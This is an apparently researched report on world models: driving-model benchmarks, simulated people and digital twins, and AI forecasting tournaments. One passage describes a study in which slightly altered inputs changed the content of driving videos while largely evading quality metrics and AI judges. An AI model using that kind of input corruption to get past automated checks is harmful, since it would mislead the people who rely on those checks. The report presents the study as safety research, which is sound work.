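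The audit also showed that test results can go out of date when a model runs on its owner's servers. Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original benchmark in October 2025, but averaged 12.7 on the same prompts in April 2026. The earlier score comes from a single run, but the later runs varied by only about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, and an old test result may then describe a version that nobody can use any more.

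### Driving models and corrupted inputs

Baraldi and colleagues also listed faults in six models that generate driving or robot scenes. In one video, a blue car suddenly appears from behind a truck. In another, traffic lights float in the air. A third shows a truck crossing a junction where a red light is followed by a green one. A model that was supposed to take a red object out of a pot moved only the lid. For each model, the researchers averaged scores between 1 and 4 for visual quality, consistency over time, agreement with the instructions, physics and, in driving scenes, traffic rules.

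| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| MagicDriveDiT | 2.7 |
| Panacea | 2.6 |
| Cosmos | 2.5 |
| This&That | 2.5 |
| Open-Sora Plan | 2.4 |
| Vista | 2.3 |

Every model scored lowest on consistency over time, at 1.8 to 2.2. A planner that relies on such a video could lose track of a car that is still there. The small differences in the overall averages aren't enough to rank the models, because the models received different inputs and produced videos of different lengths, and the judges were other AI models. Baraldi and colleagues consider human judgement more reliable.

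An experiment with deliberate errors gives some evidence of how many errors automated judges can miss. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) slightly altered the inputs to two research models that generate driving videos. They wanted to change the scene's content, for instance by adding a vehicle, without making the video look worse. Standard measures of image and video quality worsened by only about 9 and 4 percent. For the more vulnerable model, human judges found the intended change in 55 percent of attempts, while GPT-5 recognised it in only 30 percent.

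Training on the corrupted videos also made 3D object detection about 4 percent worse and route planning about 20 percent worse. The planning test was "open-loop", meaning the planner's errors didn't affect its later inputs, so the 20 percent isn't an increase in crashes. The attackers also had full access to the models' weights, and an outsider would find the attack harder. Still, the experiment shows that a check of picture quality can miss a change that makes planning worse.

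### Training and testing in the same model

Developers use world models to train other systems and to test them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger of using one model for both with a car that learns to drive in a simulation. If the simulation understates the risk of skidding in rain, the car learns to drive too fast on wet roads but still passes a test in the same simulation.

Suppose a car taking a wet bend at a certain speed skids once in 100 attempts on a real road but once in 10,000 in the model. In a test of 10,000 simulated bends, the car would skid about once, compared with about 100 times on the same number of real bends. Simulating more bends would give a more precise estimate of the model's skid rate, but that rate would still be 100 times too low.

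*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that a planner trained on a world model's output can inherit the model's faults. Wang and colleagues add that a system trained on simulated experience can keep the model's biases after it stops using the model. A second model is an effective check only if it doesn't share the first one's errors, and two models trained on the same dry-weather recordings probably share errors. The same condition applies to the flood barrier's second estimate.

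### What the benchmarks measure

Zhang and colleagues and Rädsch and colleagues describe the main tests for models of the physical world.

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| VBench | Visual quality, agreement with the prompt and smoothness |
| VideoPhy, PhyGenBench | Physical common sense in generated videos |
| Physics-IQ | Match between a generated video and a filmed experiment |
| Morpheus | Agreement with physical laws, such as conservation of energy |
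| WorldScore | Controllability, quality and dynamics of generated worlds |
| WorldModelBench | Performance of video models as world models |
| WorldArena | Visual quality and usefulness for training, testing and planning robot behaviour |
| LIBERO | Robots' success at simulated manipulation tasks |

Zhang and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that none of the benchmarks they reviewed gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Leading models still violate basic physical consistency, and a model can score well even if it reasons poorly about physics or fails when conditions change. The tests also don't measure how well decisions based on a model would turn out. An agency that wants to use a model to plan evacuations needs to know how often the recommended plan would work, including on a night unlike those in the records. It can't learn that from a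 score for video quality or for a robot's success with simulated objects.

Work published since then hasn't changed this conclusion. The October 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues separates evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about plans, behaviour and results in operation. It still treats the link between predictions and results in operation as an open research problem. Physics-IQ Verified, which came out shortly before the Stanford brief, made one test more accurate but didn't extend it to actions.

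Field testing also has limits. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car skids on fewer than one wet bend in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 bends without a skid. Some dangers are too serious to stage even once. Zhang and colleagues accept that simulation is often the only practical way to test rare and dangerous situations at scale. Simulation is most dependable for finding faults, because engineers can often check a simulated skid on a wet test track. A simulated test without a skid is weaker evidence, because the model may have the road's grip wrong. Until better methods exist, Zhang and colleagues want existing safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests, with monitoring and incident reports after deployment to catch the rare conditions that the tests miss.

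## Simulating people and societies

The wildfire commander in the opening example needs predictions about people as well as fire. After an evacuation order at 2 a.m., some residents will leave at once, some will wait to see what their neighbours do, and some will stay. A social world model has to predict how many will do each, and how the numbers would change if the order were worded differently. Many recent models of this kind consist of simulated people, each a copy of a language model that answers or acts as a particular person or type of person would.

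### How a simulated person works

The simplest way to simulate a person is to prompt a language model. A researcher describes the person (say, a 67-year-old widow who has lived in the same suburb for thirty years), the situation and the possible responses, then asks which response she would choose. Repeating the request gives a distribution of answers. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon samples" for groups of these simulated respondents.

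A *digital twin* represents a specific real person and uses much more information. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. Their program puts each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and tells the model to imitate that person. Other twins rely on questionnaires.

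A simulated person who acts over several days also needs a memory. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes 25 characters in a virtual town called Smallville. A program stored each character's experiences as text and retrieved the relevant ones when the character had to act. The language model also drew general conclusions from these memories and wrote plans. In the evaluation, 100 people judged how believable the characters' interview answers were compared with answers from simpler versions of the characters and from a human writer. The evaluation didn't measure accuracy, because the characters don't represent real people.

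To build a population, researchers choose profiles in the same proportions as a census, or weight the answers afterwards:

population share = Σ (group's share of the population × share of the group that gives the answer)

Suppose 40 percent of the suburb's adults are over 60, and the simulation predicts that 60 percent of them and 90 percent of the younger adults would leave. The predicted total is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 90 = 78 percent. This is a simulated survey, because the simulated residents don't influence each other. In a simulated society, one agent's message becomes part of another's prompt. A run over several rounds is a rollout, and an early error about a few residents can spread to their neighbours.

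### Written rules and behavioural data

Social scientists simulated populations long before language models existed. In a conventional agent-based model, a programmer writes a rule for each agent, such as "leave when three neighbouring households have left". Anyone can read the rule, change three to five and see what difference it makes. But the rule covers only situations the programmer anticipated, and it can't respond to the wording of an order. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains that in generative agent-based modelling, language models replace these hand-coded rules. The agents can then respond to any text, but researchers can no longer trace an agent's decision to leave to a specific number in a rule.

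Another approach is to train a model directly on records of behaviour. Centaur (Binz and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Meta's Llama model trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) quotes the developers' claim that such models can "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language", and notes that it has attracted pointed criticism. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies absent from the training data, their best model's predictions were 36 percent closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the model it was finetuned from.

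A model of this kind can still fail when conditions change. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) examined a related method that predicts behaviour from a language model's numerical encoding of the task description. Under new experimental conditions, some predictions were wildly inaccurate and a few reversed the true relationship. The usual validation techniques had not revealed the fault.

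### Predicting the results of experiments

A survey experiment is a good test of a social world model because it measures the effect of an intervention. Researchers randomly assign each respondent one of several messages and compare the groups' answers. In 2024 Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate preregistered experiments with representative US samples. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was similarly high for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in the training data. GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), but its predictions correlated poorly with the results of field experiments and with differences in effects between demographic groups.

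A version of this work with Ashwini Ashokkumar as lead author appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covered 70 experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 often ranked the treatments well but estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. This error doesn't lower the correlation between predicted and real effects. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still 1.

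The error matters when researchers use the prediction to plan a study. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who expects twice the real effect will recruit only a quarter of the people required.

Simulations are less accurate when an effect depends on a second factor, such as when a message persuades young people but not old ones. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of these interaction effects. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports about 78 percent accuracy on 276 economics field experiments, with weaker predictions where gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved. The 78 percent figure doesn't show whether the model also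 predicted the size of the effects correctly.

The commander could therefore use a simulation to guess which of two evacuation messages will persuade more people to leave, but the simulation would be a poor basis for estimating how many more will leave or for choosing a message for one ethnic group.

### Predicting particular people

Park and colleagues tested their twins on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. The twins picked the participant's own answer 68.85 percent of the time. But people don't always repeat themselves: when the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer to only 81.25 percent of the questions. The researchers therefore divided one figure by the other:

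normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's own consistency ≈ 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The 85 percent is a normalised accuracy, not the share of answers the twins got right. Random guessing would get 27 percent of answers right, and twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology already had a normalised accuracy of 71 percent.

A model can also score above 1. Suppose a woman would answer "yes" to a question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent, but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90 percent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10.

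Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on a wider range of new questions. They invited Americans from a public dataset, who had each already answered more than 500 questions, to take part in 19 new studies. The studies had 1,784 participants in total and measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, then answered the same questions. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale.

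| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record gave the twins no statistically significant gain in accuracy over demographics alone. It did make them better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.197. The twins' average answers were also off by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only ten or so people. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur is built on an older model or because the questions differed from its training data.

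Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Almost everyone rates honesty above junk mail, so a model that predicts only this shared preference will score well for every individual. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which is more useful for predicting which residents will refuse to leave.

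### Why averages can be right and individuals wrong

Suppose half of a town rates a proposed dam 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5. A simulation in which everyone answers 3 gets the average right, although nobody in the town holds that opinion. A second simulation has the right number of 1s and 5s but assigns them to the wrong people, so its average and spread are correct but its individual predictions are wrong.

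Errors about minorities also tend to disappear in population averages. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population and the model overstates the group's willingness to evacuate by 20 percentage points, the error shifts the average by only 1 point. A check against the average would probably miss this error, which could leave many members of the group in danger.

Peng and colleagues found several of these problems in their twins. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, answers varied less between twins than between the real people. The twins' answers were also closer to the language model's default answers than to those of the people they represented. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. They also scored almost perfectly on factual questions that real participants often got wrong. They reproduced the result of a well-known experiment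 on default options but not that of a new experiment on the same effect, probably because the published result had influenced the model's answers.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed four datasets, including the one from Peng and colleagues, by dividing each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + person's general tendency + person's view on this question + noise

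One dataset contained repeated answers from the same people, which helped separate stable views from noise. Of the variation around a question's average answer, people's general tendencies accounted for 6.4 percent, their views on the particular question for 54.8 percent and noise for 38.8 percent. A perfect model could therefore explain 61.2 percent of the variation, while the language model explained 5.3 percent.

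In all four datasets, the language model was less accurate than a baseline that predicted each participant would give the average answer of the others. This baseline can't be computed for a question that real people haven't yet been asked, so it isn't fair to require every simulation to beat it. Still, the comparison makes accuracy scores harder to interpret, because a prediction can score high without any information about the individual. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents and found that 35 checked only averages.

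*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality tests. Even when given texts a person had written, most models made predictions about that person that were close to their predictions for people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception.

### Whether richer data help

Park and colleagues report better results in a later version of their paper, where they use Claude Opus 5.5 and give some twins both interviews and survey answers. The first row of the table comes from a comparison on 200 participants.

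| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the person's own answers | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The third row shows stereotyping. A model told that someone is conservative tends to give that person conservative views on everything, while real people are less predictable. The richer data reduced this tendency but did not remove it. They also reversed one of Peng and colleagues' findings. Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person they simulated more often than with a model that had no personal information (73 percent against 64), whereas twins built only from demographics agreed more with that model.

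The richer data didn't improve predictions of behaviour when money was at stake. In five economic games, the twins' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the data they had. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people who played again two weeks later differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated effects in experiments were still almost five times too large, although that figure comes from only five experiments.

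The two groups' results differ partly because they asked the twins different things. In the interviews, people directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions Park and colleagues scored, and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues' new studies were often less related to the information the twins had been given. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within one dataset. People's particular views accounted for about half of the variation on both policy questions and other questions. The twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of this on policy questions but only 0.4 on the others.

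In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the variation between people than GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its simulated population look more realistic, increasing the spread of its predictions from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, but it also made the model worse at predicting particular people's views.

These individual errors limit how much a simulation can save on a survey. Researchers can ask a small sample of real people, measure the twins' average error on that sample and use it to correct the twins' answers for a larger group. If twins are free and unlimited, the best such correction leaves

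variance with twins ≈ (1 − r²) × variance without twins

where r is the correlation between twins and real people on the question. With r = 0.2, a survey that needed 1,000 people would still need about 960. With r = 0.7 it would need about 510. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found little of the necessary individual-level information in 12 reconstructed behavioural studies, even where twins reproduced the average effects. With small human samples, the gains in precision were often unstable. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, also call the replacement of human subjects unreliable, and recommend using predictions to supplement human data.

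### Simulations of whole societies

Researchers have simulated far larger populations than those in the twin studies. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* mentions OASIS, a simulation of social media with up to one million agents, and Project Sid, which ran up to about 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft. *Conditional Endorsement* lists a simulation of universal basic income with more than 10,000 agents. Light Society, published in 2025, simulated trust games and the spread of opinions with up to one billion agents.

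A larger number of agents doesn't make a prediction more accurate if the agents share their errors, which is likely when they all run on the same language model. If each agent's error has standard deviation σ and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, the error of the average over n agents has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each agent's error has a standard deviation (σ) of 10 points and the errors of any two agents have a correlation (ρ) of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average is 5.07 points for 100 agents and 5.00 for a million. Adding more agents doesn't remove the remaining 5 points because they come from errors the agents share.

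The comparisons developers made with real behaviour matter more. SocioVerse, a 2025 system from a group at Fudan University, draws its agents' profiles from a pool of 10 million social media users. Its developers compared simulated results with a US presidential election and a Chinese national economic survey, among other things. Tests against real outcomes are more informative than judgements of believability, but these outcomes are mostly totals. A model can match an election result without predicting how the vote would have changed under a different policy. No record of a billion people's exchanges exists to compare with Light Society's largest runs.

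*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) includes a more demanding check, comparing its system with simpler methods on questions left out of the training data. The system starts from a conventional statistical estimate for each group and uses a language model to adjust it. It put 4.5 percent of a group's answers in the wrong category, compared with 5.1 percent for the statistical model alone and 5.6 percent when the national result was used for every group. The simulation therefore improved on a very simple method by about one percentage point.

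The system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 percent of the time, against 76.8 percent for the statistical model. However, the questions used to calculate the error figures came from families of surveys that the system had seen in training. On another set of new questions, its error was 4.7 percent, compared with 3.7 and 3.3 percent for two models that the researchers accessed through a provider.

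### Simulated customers and voters

Simile, a company in Palo Alto that builds on Park and colleagues' research, sells simulated consumers to businesses. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $2 billion in July 2026 and that its stated goal is to model all eight billion people. Its clients include Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront. The pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 AI twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine.

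Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99 percent, based on its own figures. Interpreting them requires knowing how accuracy was measured and what baseline it was compared with. In Peng and colleagues' studies, random answers were 63 percent accurate, and a model with no information about the person was 73 percent accurate. For CVS, the relevant test would be whether more patients took their medicine under the plan selected using the twins than under an alternative.

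Aaru, a competitor, raised money in December 2025 at a headline valuation of 1 billion dollars. It had used simulated voters to predict a narrow victory for Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential election, which she lost. One close election is little evidence about a method, because a coin toss would have had an even chance of picking the winner. A better test would compare Aaru's predicted vote shares with the results and with ordinary polls across many states and elections.

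### Simulated leaders in a crisis

Military planners use wargames to study how leaders might behave in a crisis, and a language model can play the leaders cheaply. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts showed a similar overall pattern of decisions but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose.

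The results also depended on how the researchers ran the simulation. A model that decided directly for a team behaved differently from one that first wrote a discussion between the team's members, and the members disagreed unrealistically little in these discussions. Describing a player as a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. This is a serious defect for planners, who usually want to know how different leaders' responses would differ. The experts were also only stand-ins for real decision-makers, since nobody in a wargame faces a real war.

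In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play against one another in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. The study had no human players for comparison, so the result is evidence about the models, not about how governments would act.

### Pilot studies and models of a nation

The best-supported use of simulated people is in cheap pilot studies. A health agency with twenty versions of a vaccination message could simulate all of them, test the four most promising on real people and choose from those results. The high correlations in survey experiments support this use, and overestimated effects do less harm because the human test measures them again. Bickley adds that in Ashokkumar and colleagues' study, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.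 In Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico*, the sociologist Jacy Anthis thinks one more year of work could bring substantial improvements.

A simulated pilot can still discard a useful message. If a version works well only for a small group, and the model predicts differences between groups poorly, that version may never reach the human test. The evidence comes mainly from text-based experiments in the United States. Bickley warns that simulation is riskier for emerging issues, fast-moving events and populations that rarely appear in online data.

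*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* accepts social world models only for bounded systems, such as a small organisation, with clearly defined participants, rules, possible interventions and time horizons. The paper objects to modelling whole nations because societies keep changing, people respond to predictions about them, and groups want incompatible things. Beliefs and intentions are also only partly observable, and collecting enough data to infer them could require intrusive surveillance. The paper therefore opposes using social models for unbounded population-wide forecasting, mass profiling, automated governance or high-stakes decisions about individuals.

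These positions lead to the same conclusion about a pilot study with a fixed set of messages and a human test at the end, but to different conclusions about projects such as Simile's simulation of eight billion people or the simulated basic income. The Shanghai team argues from general features of societies, not from experiments, and economists already forecast national populations with simpler models. But those economists can compare their predictions with results every quarter, while a simulation of a basic income has no such record. Researchers can check parts of it against trials of cash payments, but a trial with a few thousand people doesn't show how wages, rents and taxes would change if everyone received the money.

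## Forecasting events and life outcomes

Forecasting tournaments produce results within months because every question has a deadline, whereas nobody can yet check a simulated basic income against results. Language models now compete in these tournaments against both crowds of amateurs and people selected for their accuracy. Most questions are about what will happen rather than what an action would cause, so the results test only part of what a social world model has to do.

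### How a language-model forecaster works

A typical forecaster is a general-purpose language model inside a program that guides its research. The program has the model split a question into smaller ones, search for evidence, discard old or irrelevant pages and estimate a probability. It repeats the estimate several times, often with models from different companies, and combines the results.

In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the author asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7 percent, citing the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the low demand for preventing a mild illness.

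Suppose three runs give 60, 70 and 80 percent. The simplest way to combine them is to take the average, 70 percent. *Recalibration* then corrects a bias in the forecaster's past answers. If events that it rated at 70 percent have happened 78 percent of the time, its forecasts are too cautious. A formula called Platt scaling can push them further from 50 percent:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

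Here p is the original probability and q is the corrected one. Developers choose a and b to fit questions whose answers they already know. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 78 percent, and a forecast of 30 percent becomes 22 percent.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better.

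Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance to an interest-rate cut that happens and a 30 percent chance to a strike that doesn't. The Brier scores, which are the squared differences between forecast and outcome, are 0.04 and 0.09, for an average of 0.065. A bolder forecaster who gives the same events 100 and 80 percent scores 0 and 0.64, for an average of 0.32. That is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50 percent to everything.

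*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares the steps by Brier score, where lower is better. In a live test of one system, the score was 3.6 times as high without search as with it. Platt scaling lowered the scores of tournament entries by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. At first, the choice of language model mattered more than anything built around it. By autumn 2025, most entrants used a leading model, and the best research programs improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

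### Results against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with rounds of 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from templates and statistics on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. The other half are "market" questions from prediction platforms, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. *Superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, set the human standard.

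In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values mean the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

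There is much less data on human forecasters than on AI systems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, counts 39 superforecasters who made forecasts once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had answers, while some AI systems had up to 3,076 answered market questions. The superforecasters and AI systems had no questions in common, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, Cassi led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6 on the Brier Index. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, always answering 50 percent scores 50 on this index, and perfect foresight scores 100.

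Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, which they had little opportunity to do in the 2024 test. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

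Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. It compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of its Pro Forecasters on questions about the future. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the Pros, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
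| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is roughly 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. If the Pros gave that outcome 70 percent, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57 percent, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8 percent. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Scored individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding many weaker forecasters made the combined forecast worse.

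On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil, whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning AI in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

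The Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and it rewards being close to the answer for longest, which favors a program that can update every forecast daily. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) likens such tournaments to exhibition matches; its author works with the forecasting company Preseen.

### Leaked answers and easy questions

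Live tournaments take months, so developers often use *backtests*. They restrict a model to information available at a past date and ask it about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways answers can leak into these tests. In 2021, for example, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model tested in 2025 could deduce from the date that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet have marked "yes" as correct. For similar reasons, at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset and 10 percent in another could be answered without forecasting.

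Search engines can leak information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded pages dated after December 2018, the results still prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

Small leaks matter because the differences between forecasters are small. If a forecaster's Brier score is 0.20 on questions without leaks, and a tenth of the questions reveal their answers, its average improves to 0.18. That change is larger than the superforecasters' lead over LLMs, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had earlier estimated at 0.017, or about a year of AI progress.

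In 2024, Phan and colleagues claimed superhuman forecasting based on a backtest with 177 questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the model beat the human crowd only after the researchers applied Platt scaling to its forecasts but not to the crowd's. The model scored 0.0934 with the scaling and 0.0999 without it, while the crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that fixing the flaws they identify would make the published results worse.

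Asking about the future prevents leaked outcomes, but easy questions can still make a forecaster look good. If an event happens in 5 percent of cases, someone who always answers 5 percent will average a Brier score of 0.0475, where lower is better. Superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench in October 2025, but on harder questions. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a market price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders already considered those outcomes nearly certain.

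A forecaster can also copy the crowd, because ForecastBench's market questions come with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. The institute's own simple models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without this price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price the forecasters saw, although Dominus describes it as the price they saw. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better.

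### Why life outcomes are hard to predict

Tournament questions mostly concern public events, which have news coverage and often a betting price, but someone predicting a family's future has neither. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The data covered 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables. The organisers gave the teams the true outcomes for half the families and used other families to score the predictions.

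They measured success by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions / squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and one no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model did almost as well with only four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and one related measurement from when the child was nine.

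For a yes-or-no outcome, this squared error is the Brier score. Suppose 5 percent of families are evicted. Predicting 5 percent for every family scores 0.0475, and a model with an R² of 0.05 improves that only to 0.045. Such a model barely distinguishes the families who will be evicted from those who won't, even though a score of 0.045 would look excellent in a forecasting tournament.

The average error has two parts. If x is the recorded data, y the outcome and f(x) the model's prediction, then

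E[(y − f(x))²] = E[Var(y | x)] + E[(E[y | x] − f(x))²]

The first part of the prediction error is the variation in outcomes between families whose recorded data are identical. It comes from missing data, such as a helpful teacher whom no survey asked about, and from chance events, such as a factory closing when the child is 12. The second part is the model's error in estimating the average outcome for such families, which is large when there are too few comparable cases. Ten yes-or-no facts can divide families into 1,024 groups, with an average of about two of the Challenge's 2,121 training families in each. Data on more families would reduce the second part, and better surveys would reduce the first, but no survey at age nine could record a later accident.

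The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the true outcomes, and the teams tended to be wrong about the same families. This suggests that missing data and chance contributed to the errors. But all the teams learned from the same families, so having too few cases may explain part of the pattern. Lundberg and colleagues, who interviewed 40 of the families for a 2024 study, concluded that many life outcomes will remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

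The Challenge took place before today's language models existed, so it doesn't test them directly. A newer model could make better use of the recorded data, but it would still be limited by the same missing facts and later accidents. What counts as chance also depends on when the forecast is made. Nobody can foresee a layoff five years ahead, but it may be quite likely a week ahead, once the employer has filed for bankruptcy.

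### Whether prediction needs a theory

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the difficulty lies in theory as well as data. A good physical theory explains many observations with few assumptions and usually lets people calculate how uncertain its predictions are. Its limits are also known. Engineers know in advance, for example, not to use Newton's mechanics at speeds close to that of light. Theories in history, psychology and economics have vaguer limits and less systematic support. Worden expects that even a better theory of human behaviour would probably imply that the behaviour is unpredictable.

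One reply is that useful probabilities don't require a theory. A car insurer can set prices without knowing why any particular driver will crash, as long as conditions stay similar and it has records of many drivers. Worden partly accepts this, since he allows for social models that give broad ranges of probability. The tournament results support the reply for questions with many precedents.

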